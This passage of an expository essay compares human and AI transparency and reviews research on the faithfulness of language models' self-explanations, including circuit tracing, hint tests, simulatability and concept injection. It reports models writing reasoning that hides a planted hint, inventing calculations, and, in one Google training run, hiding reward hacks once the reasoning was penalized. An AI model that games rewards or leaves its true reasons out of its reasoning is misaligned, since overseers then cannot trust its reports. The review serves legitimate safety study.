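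Peters doesn't think opacity always rules out trust. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues, against another philosopher, that scientists can take responsibility for the results of opaque AI, partly because human thinking is opaque too.

### Whether the human standard is high enough

Even if people and machines were equally opaque, machines might still not be transparent enough. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard.

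Their first argument uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the aircraft's stability system a false reading of the plane's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. Described in terms of beliefs and desires, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description is accurate, but it leaves out the fact an engineer most needs to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

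Günther and Kasirzadeh grant that people sometimes need explanations of this kind too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than any intention does. But scientists often can't trace a person's decision to the design of the brain, and nobody can easily rewire a brain to correct it. Engineers can often trace an algorithm's decision to its design and correct it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide, and so should examine algorithms more closely unless the drawbacks are too great.

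The stability system was not a neural network, and an accident investigator needs a different explanation from a loan applicant. Still, the argument exposes a weakness in the case against double standards. Zerilli and colleagues accepted that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines could become far more accurate and fair than people. They did not think this reasoning applied to explanations, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. There is now a good case that they can be, since researchers can record every activation in a network, change any of them and rerun the same decision. A rule that everyone be as transparent as they reasonably can is also a single standard, even though it requires more of those who can be more transparent.

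The second argument is about what Günther and Kasirzadeh call *proper black boxes*. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures and relies on a feature such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. Nobody can say what belief about dogs this corresponds to. It might be true that the network would have seen a dog in one particular picture if a certain pixel had been blue, but the same change might make no difference in the next picture. A simpler program could approximate the feature in words, but nobody could check whether the words were faithful to it. For such networks, Günther and Kasirzadeh say, only an explanation of the design is left.

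If this is right, it counts against the claim that AI is at least as transparent as people, because people can offer reasons that help others predict them. How often it applies depends on how many of a network's important features people can learn to recognise, and the evidence on single neurons suggests they can learn to recognise more than Günther and Kasirzadeh's example implies. A formula for the feature would also be little use to someone the network had rejected. Zerilli and colleagues could add that people also rely on things they can't put into words, such as a lender's liking for a well-dressed applicant.

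Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but objects that its hidden processes are more dangerous. Human thinking is opaque, but it evolved slowly, is similar from person to person, and has a long track record. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. In an extreme case that worries some philosophers, an AI might carry out an instruction by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do this, however opaque their thinking. A less extreme worry is that an algorithm could discriminate in new ways that are harder to discover than familiar human prejudice. Hill adds that if new kinds of humans appeared as quickly and varied as much as AI systems do, people shouldn't trust them with decisions either, so holding AI to a higher standard isn't prejudice against machines.

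Hill probably overstates how safe human thinking is, since people with ordinary brains have started wars and organised famines. But the main point requires only that people be more predictable than a new kind of system. It also explains why people accept human decision-makers who can't fully explain themselves. Most people have a good idea of what a judge might do and what no judge would do, and they get it more from experience than from judges' explanations. By the same reasoning, a long and varied record of testing could make up for some of a machine's opacity, provided the machine didn't change much over that time.

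### Whether people only think they understand a judge

If people can predict each other because they share a psychology, they have some reason to find human decision-makers less mysterious. But they may also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested this in *The Human Black-Box* (2022) with the method used to demonstrate the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people become less confident that they understand something after trying to explain it.

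They ran three online experiments with about 400 people each. Participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist reading scans. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. Half of the participants rated how well they understood the process, from 1 to 7, before trying to explain it. The other half explained it first. The table gives the average ratings:

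| Task | Person, rated first | Algorithm, rated first | Person, explained first | Algorithm, explained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants who had not yet tried to explain the process were much more confident about people than about algorithms, by about 0.9 to 1 standard deviation. Among those who explained first, the gap was only about 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings were lower after explaining in every case, but the difference was greater for people. This extra drop was small, accounting for 2–3% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain.

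Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does much the same. In another experiment with 400 people, they told some that assessing the risk of reoffending is easy for ordinary people and others that it is very hard. This time, everyone rated their understanding before and after explaining. Among those who had heard it was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Among those who had heard it was hard, ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

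In another experiment, some participants described how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm before rating their understanding. This cut the fall in ratings from 1.06 points to 0.36 for the radiologist but made no significant difference for the algorithm.

This is good evidence that people feel they understand human decision-makers better than they can explain them, partly because they imagine themselves in the job. That feeling may be one reason they demand less transparency from people. But the researchers measured only how well participants felt they understood, not whether they could predict what a judge or an algorithm would decide. Someone may be unable to describe how judges assess risk and still predict correctly that a judge will treat a tenth burglary more severely than a first. Participants also weren't told how the particular judge or algorithm worked, so the results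 may not apply to people who have seen an explanation.

Bonezzi and colleagues wonder whether people hold algorithms to unreasonably high standards. Their results could explain why people might hold a double standard for a bad reason, but they don't rule out good reasons for one.

### Repeated errors, responsibility and privacy

One possible good reason to hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people is that a single algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that presidents and supreme courts do too, and that higher stakes call for closer scrutiny whoever is deciding. This is a good answer to the concern about how many people are affected, but not to the concern that an algorithm can repeat the same error in many decisions.

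Suppose each of three lenders wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all three has a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.05³) of being rejected by all of them. If all three use the same model, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 1 in 20. Human lenders' mistakes aren't fully independent either, because they may share prejudices. Correcting a shared model once also corrects it for every lender. But someone has to find the error first, which makes inspecting a widely used model more worthwhile than inspecting any one loan officer.

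A second difference is that people can be punished for bad decisions. Zerilli and colleagues think this has no bearing on transparency, because punishment is meant to counter bad motives that machines don't have. That reason seems insufficient, because holding someone responsible can also help compensate victims and give someone a reason to prevent the next mistake. Peng points out that there is no general agreement on whether to blame the company that sells a system, the developers who write its code or the data scientists who build the model.

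The philosopher Christian List argues that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers make it moral or someone agrees in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that the demand for moral AI is too onerous and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. A law could also make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, however it happened. Responsibility is therefore a reason for transparency mainly where blame depends on what went wrong, as it did with the single sensor.

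Privacy is a simpler reason to treat people and machines differently. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in a note that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive forms of transparency. Even if a scanner could reveal a judge's real motives, there would be strong objections to using it after every sentencing. Those objections don't apply to examining a program's activations, although its training data may contain private information about people.

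Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their systems closed. Bonezzi and colleagues describe the case of Eric Loomis, who appealed against a six-year sentence because the court had relied partly on a proprietary algorithm's assessment of his risk of reoffending. Strahovnik's *Transparency of AI Systems and Human Judgement* distinguishes this kind of deliberate secrecy from opacity caused by the public's lack of technical skill or by the complexity of what an algorithm has learned. People's poor knowledge of their own minds may be a fair comparison for that complexity, but it doesn't justify companies keeping their systems secret.

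### Reasons required by law

EU law gives people a right to some explanation of automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that data protection law entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. If a company believes that this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people significantly affected by a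 decision based on a high-risk AI system ask the organisation that used it for an explanation. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed obligations for high-risk systems shortly before then, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports, which leaves some doubt about how soon people can rely on Article 86. Human officials have duties too, since Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions, and the Court of Justice's statute requires its judgments to state reasons.

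Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, but they don't have to show that those reasons were the real causes. Bonezzi and colleagues write that judges have no obligation to explain how they make decisions, which is right in this sense but misleading if it suggests that judges needn't give reasons. A judgment has to be justified by the grounds it states, whatever led the judge to it. When a program makes the decision, the Court of Justice requires an explanation closer to the real cause, because a company must describe what was actually done with the person's data. So the law applies a mild double standard, though it requires far less than an account of every weight in a network.

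### Choosing between two opaque deciders

The comparison with people is most useful when someone has to choose between a person and a machine. Suppose a parole board can rely on an official whose predictions are right 60% of the time or a program that is right 70% of the time, and neither can fully explain how it reaches them. Rejecting the program just because it can't fully explain itself would be a mistake, since the official can't either. The board would still have good reasons to ask whether the program keeps making the same mistake, how it handles unusual prisoners and who is responsible if it fails.

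People's poor explanations of their own decisions don't excuse developers from explaining their programs' decisions better. Judges can't inspect their own brains and shouldn't be forced to, but neither excuse applies to a developer who could find the cause of a program's decision with reasonable effort. If judges' stated reasons are often unreliable, that may also be a reason to check judges more closely, for example by comparing their sentences in similar cases, rather than to check machines less.

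## Whether a language model's account of itself is true

Researchers can sometimes compare a language model's stated reasons with what happened inside the model, which nobody can do with a judge's stated reasons and brain. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. However, circuit tracing showed that the model had used a different method.

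### Two paths to 95

The model worked out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately, then combined them:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Add them | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, and neither path carries a 1. (The features on the first path respond to ranges of numbers, so their labels don't add up exactly.)

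Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "6 + 9" is active even in text that contains no sums. In one example, the model predicts the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The journal publishes one volume number a year, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit path. The evidence that it never carries a 1 is weaker, because circuit tracing can miss parts of a computation, but the two paths are enough to produce the answer without carrying.

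Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the model's account of how it does arithmetic differs from the method it uses. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do arithmetic internally without any such guide, so its explanation need not match its method.

The model's account is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. It also gives a good reason to believe that the sum is 95. But anyone who went to school could have given the same account without knowing anything about the model, much as a stranger could have guessed why someone enjoyed a party.

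### Planting a hint

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. In a less laborious test, modeled on the experiments on people, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models accurately explain their own answers. In one version, they showed a model several worked multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always "(A)". The model then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when (A) was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported the choice without mentioning the pattern.

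Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a similar test on models that write a long *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model sets out before its final answer. The test works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
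4. Count how many of these chains of thought mention the hint.

If a hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the chains of thought mention the hint, the rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25%, and DeepSeek R1 averaged 39%. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so researchers have to allow for switches the hint didn't cause.

Circuit tracing can reveal more about such cases. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it had active features for the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but Anthropic found no sign of one. When given a hint about the final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number, which made its written reasoning misleading, not just incomplete.

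Hint tests are becoming less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that researchers can test whether a model admits to using a hint only when the hint changes its answer, which seldom happens with newer models. If a hint changes only four answers in a thousand, a second admission raises the rate from 25% to 50%. They also quote Anthropic's concession, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models, which may be more honest about hints or may just ignore them.

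### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can also affect what a model leaves out of its reasoning. Developers often penalise *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which such a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought as well.

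Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training,

- hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent,
- signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and
- the share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

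In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. Penalizing the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

If the run had begun with 1,000 hacks and the number had grown in line with the signs of hacking, the model would have left 112 hacks unmentioned at the start and about 459 out of 1,260 at the end. The hacks it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, so part of the 61% drop may reflect a change in vocabulary rather than fewer admissions. A developer who judged the run by its hacking vocabulary would have thought hacking was becoming much rarer when it was increasing.

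Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Two small runs support this policy, though they can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. They don't rule out every kind of training on explanations, because the penalty applied to any mention of a hack, true or not. Developers could instead reward explanations that match what the model does.

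Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than any current model on a benchmark of this skill. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model that is good at this could presumably leave things out of its written reasoning more easily if it had a reason to.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

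Mayne and colleagues propose a test that still works on models that ignore hints. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

For example, a model reads a patient's record, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then sees the record of another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses the first model's decision about this patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers compare both guesses with the first model's actual decision.

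They measure the benefit with a number they call *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right in 80 of 100 cases without explanations and 86 with them, the gain is (0.86 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.3, or 30% of the possible improvement. If it had been right in only 60 cases without explanations, the same six extra correct guesses would give a gain of only 0.15, because there was more room to improve. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

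Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five other models as predictors. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models.

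Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the explanations. A model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. The researchers asked two models the same questions many times to estimate the highest achievable gain. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with an actual gain of 35.6%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

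Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 controlled a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model went straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

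This looks like a respectable reason covering for an unstated one, as in the college admissions decisions that Lipton described. Mayne and colleagues found little sign that such cases were typical. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, but changes in education and occupation did. They concluded that models mostly had trouble putting relevant considerations into words. Still, the gain was only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes, so explanations were least informative where people might most want the real reason.

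The test also misses some false explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carries the 1 is wrong about its method, but would still let an observer predict its answer to almost any easy sum. Simulatability gain measures how well an explanation conveys which facts affect a model's answer and in which direction, but reveals little about how the network combines them. Many users need only the first kind of information, such as a patient who wants to know whether age affected a diagnosis.

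These results are compatible with the poor ones from hint tests. A hint test selects cases in which a model was swayed by something that would be a bad justification for its answer, while Mayne and colleagues used ordinary decisions in which the relevant facts were visible. People also explain a choice between homes much more accurately than a choice between identical stockings.

### Whether a model knows more than an observer

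An explanation can be useful even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This is a version of the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson used on people. The table gives the average gain for the three strongest models in each family:

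| Family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences don't match exactly because of rounding.)

Models' own explanations were better in every family, even when the outside explainer was a stronger model. However, the outsiders' explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so a capable outsider with the question and the answer could have guessed most of what these explanations convey. Part of the advantage may come from a model reading its own chain of thought, but this can't explain the result for Gemma 3, which doesn't write one.

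Felix Binder and colleagues had earlier tested privileged access by asking models to predict themselves. They trained one model to answer questions about what it would do, such as whether its reply to a request would favour the short-term or the long-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour, yet the first model still predicted itself better. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed too. But this worked only for simple tasks, and the models failed to predict longer or more complicated responses.

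Siyuan Song and colleagues raised a difficulty for such comparisons. They asked models about language, for example which of two sentences was grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of most other models. But according to the summary in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), this advantage was largely due to similarity, since the replies matched the probabilities of closely similar models about as well.

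The same objection might apply to the table above, since each outside explainer came from a different family than the model it explained. A GPT-5 model may explain its own decisions slightly better than a Claude model can because it would make similar decisions on similar grounds, not because it consults anything internal. Using a near-copy of each model as the outside explainer would help settle this.

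In a second paper, Song and colleagues discuss what should count as introspection. Other researchers had suggested that a model shows a minimal form of it if it can infer its own *temperature*, a setting for how random its output is, from text it has just written. The temperature is causally linked to the model's report because it affects the text, which affects the report. Song and colleagues reply that another model could read the same text and draw the same conclusion. They would reserve the word "introspection" for cases where the model has privileged access to its own state. Their definition seems more useful here, because a report that anyone could have made from the outside adds nothing to what we can learn by watching the model.

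### Putting a concept into a model's activations

A more direct approach is to change a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that do this. Researchers first find a direction in a model's activations that represents a concept, such as oceans. They tell the model that they may inject a thought, add this direction to its activations, and ask whether it notices anything. In other runs, they ask the same question without injecting anything.

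The runs without an injection matter because a model that always answered yes would catch every injection. *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the experiment on open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that Anthropic's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. So when these models reported an injected concept, they were usually responding to an actual injection, but they missed most of the injections.

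The result depends on the strength of the injection and on how the model was trained. VentureBeat reports that models often failed to notice weak injections, while strong ones left them unable to talk about anything but the injected concept. Some versions trained only to be helpful often reported an injection when there was none. Researchers could check only the claim that a certain concept was present. Any details a model added about how the thought felt or where it came from may have been confabulated.

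In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found moderate detection with no false alarms. They trace the ability mostly to the later training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Ferrara found no such ability in eight smaller models with public weights, the largest with 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered a model's activations, asked it whether anything had changed, and compared the replies with those from unaltered runs. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a stronger "something changed" response than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

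However, these models had the relevant information close to the point where they produced their answers, even though the answers didn't reflect it. In two of the models, a simple formula applied to the activations distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. The same formula made no errors when Ferrara applied it to the last layer before the model wrote its answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no reply, but its confidence in that reply varied and scored 0.647.

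This makes it unsafe to assume that any given model can introspect, but it doesn't contradict the results on Claude, since the two sets of models differ in size and training. Ferrara also cites studies suggesting that models detect an alteration much more reliably than they identify it, that an injection may simply make a model more likely to answer yes, and that models can't reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to their input.

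A model could score perfectly on these tests by detecting when something strange has happened, yet still be unable to explain accurately why it gave an ordinary answer. Similarly, a person can tell that they are dizzy without knowing why they chose one home over another.

### Training models to report on themselves

If models hold information that they don't express in words, training might teach them to report it. Ferrara tested a model that researchers had trained to report this kind of alteration. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, although its training had not included these alterations.

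Another method uses an *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a model. Developers train the adapter on models with known behaviours they have implanted. They can then attach it to another model and ask that model what it has learned to do.

A model trained to explain itself may only learn to recite the kind of explanation its developers reward. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling*. In one task, their main model, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint. They ran each question with and without the hint to measure the hint's effect. They then trained the model to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed, while penalising it for drifting from its original answers.

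Some drift happened anyway, which made it possible to test whether the model was reciting its training or describing itself. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation, which is used in training, is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B either way. If it is reciting the explanation it was trained on, it will still say that the answer would change, but if it is describing its current behavior, it will say that the answer would stay the same.

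In cases of conflict, the models usually described their current behaviour:

| Task | Share of conflicts in which the explanation matched current behaviour |
|---|---|
| Questions with a hint | 79% |
| Moral judgements, told as the user's own story or someone else's | 82% |
| Refusing a request, depending on the user's stated role | 63% |

Nobody had trained the models on explanations of this new behaviour. The result disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty for drift, and the models then described their old behaviour better than their current one. Guo and colleagues think the explanations used in training have to stay roughly true of the model as it changes. In one experiment, the effect appeared when at least about 70% of them matched the model's current behaviour and collapsed at 60%. But another experiment, with different training speeds, didn't fit this account, so other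 factors probably matter.

The training worked even when the explanations described a different model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which were right about Qwen only 53% of the time, and Qwen's explanations then matched its own behaviour in 69% of cases. They matched in 88% of cases when it was trained on explanations of its own original behaviour. This is some evidence that developers can make a model's answers and explanations agree quite well on one narrow question. But each model in the study was trained and tested on a single task, so nobody knows how well it would explain anything else.

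### Whether the report comes from what it describes

An accurate report may still be right only by luck. Suppose a driver says he takes the ring road because it is quicker, and that is his reason, but he says so only because it's what everyone says about ring roads. His report is true but doesn't come from the state it describes. In people, researchers can't easily tell such a report from one that does come from the state, but in a network they can change the state and see whether the report changes too.

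Guo and colleagues copied activations between two questions that had the same kind of hint but led the model to give different answers and explanations. At each layer and position in the text, they measured how far the copied activations moved the answer and how far they moved the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so the activations that shaped the answer mostly shaped the explanation too.

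Some correlation is expected, because the model has to read the question both to answer it and to explain its answer, so disrupting the reading will affect both. For comparison, the model trained without the penalty for drift, which didn't track its own behaviour, had a correlation of 0.527. The difference suggests that training made the explanations depend more on whatever produced the answers.

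To study reports about preferences, Atkinson and colleagues invented 100 characters and gave each a set of weights for five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and only a little about its price. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products as each character would, without stating the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. They compared its reports with the weights its choices implied.

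After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. By step 3,000, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences accurately without being trained to do so.

The researchers then removed what the model had learned, a few layers at a time. In the later version, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the network. Perhaps the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. To test this, the researchers took a smaller model that had learned to choose well but not to report accurately, and retrained it while allowing changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate, even though fewer of its weights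 could change.

In a final experiment, they trained 32 pairs of models. In each pair, both models chose well but only one reported accurately. They scored how much each part of a model mattered for choosing and for reporting, and compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means the same parts mattered in the same proportions. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed between an eighth and a twelfth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

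This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices often draw on the same stored information. It is less useful for checking an individual model, because the two groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate reporter with a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", one that is right for the wrong reason. They also can't explain why two smaller models gave reports that were worse than guesses.

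People usually want an explanation to tell them how a model reached its answer, and neither study asked for that. Atkinson and colleagues asked for the report in a separate conversation, where the model had not made any choice, so it could report only a lasting preference and not what happened during a particular decision. Guo and colleagues asked what would happen without a hint. Neither question would have revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku got to 95.

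### People and models on similar tests

Researchers have given people and models several tests that are similar enough to compare:

| Test | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a planted influence | Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's swinging cord | 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 39% (DeepSeek R1) mentioned the hint |
| Report how much each attribute mattered | Average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, 0.57 for films | 0.25 early in training and 0.83 later (Qwen3-32B) |
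| Do better than outside observers | Yes, by 0.17 to 0.25 in correlation | Yes, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of simulatability gain |

The first row is the loosest comparison. Maier's participants were persistently questioned about how they had solved the problem, while the models were only writing out their reasoning, which is closer to thinking aloud. A model might also have left out the hint because its training discouraged mentioning hints, whereas the participants seem not to have known that the cord had helped them.

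The results in the second row are much more comparable, because both studies inferred from choices how much weight each attribute carried and compared that with the reported weights. On these figures, a trained model reports the weights about as well as people choosing homes. But the people had no special training and were describing their own tastes across nine attributes, while the model had practised the choices extensively and was describing an invented character's tastes across five.

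The units in the third row differ too much to compare directly, but the advantage looks larger for people. Observers fell well short of them even after seeing all their choices, while outside models that had seen a single answer achieved about nine tenths of the benefit of a model's own explanations.

In a rough counterpart to the experiment in which people defended a photograph they had not chosen, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model tended to call the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the word's meaning into the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. This suggests that the model checked the word against its earlier internal state and not just against the text. People missed most of the swapped photographs, but one stranger's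 face swapped for another is much harder to spot than an out-of-place word.

Some tests can be run on models but not on people. As Ferrara points out, an experimenter can't set a specific representation in a person's brain and ask about it, so concept injection has no human version. The closest thing is the research on split-brain patients. Researchers also can't ask a person the same question with and without a hint and be sure that the first attempt didn't affect the second. With a model they can start afresh each time, so they can identify the influence on a single answer, whereas most of the human experiments could identify it only for a group.

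None of these studies of models used anything like the long guided interviews that helped people notice swapped photographs. Simulatability gain could be measured in people by testing whether someone's explanation helps others predict that person's next choice, but the human studies described earlier didn't include this test. Until someone runs it, nobody can say whether a person's explanation is a better guide to their behaviour than a model's explanation is to its own.

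## Tools for putting questions to a network

A model's account of itself may be wrong, so researchers also examine its activations. They can use a probe to answer one question, which they fix in advance. Newer tools can take any question in plain English, or describe an activation without one.

### Probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones. To build a probe, they run the model on thousands of labelled statements, record the activations h at one layer, and train the formula

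p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

to predict the labels. Here w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the language model alone. Between 2016 and 2019, Barez and colleagues recount, researchers used probes to build up a large catalogue of what networks represent, including sentence length and the grammatical roles of words.

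One problem is that the probe may have learned the answer itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a *control task* to detect this. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they would give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective. The network can't have learned these labels, because someone invented them afterwards. A probe that gets them right must have memorised which label goes with which word. The useful number is therefore

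selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a simple probe scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task, while a larger probe scores 97% and 93%. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 25 for the simple one. Its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network because it does nearly as well on meaningless labels.

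Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers can delete the direction that the probe reads:

h′ = h − (w·h ÷ w·w) w

If the probe's direction is w = (3, 4) and an activation is h = (2, 1), then w·h = 10 and w·w = 25, so h′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). Now w·h′ = 0. Every activation treated this way has a dot product of 0 with w, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them. If the model still behaves as before, it wasn't relying on that direction. It might have a second copy of the information in another direction, so researchers usually train a new probe on what is left and repeat the deletion until no probe succeeds.

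### Reading a layer as words

A probe needs labelled examples and a new training run for every question. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous nostalgebraist published in 2020, needs neither. A language model's last step is to multiply the numbers in its residual stream by a fixed matrix, W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of tokens.

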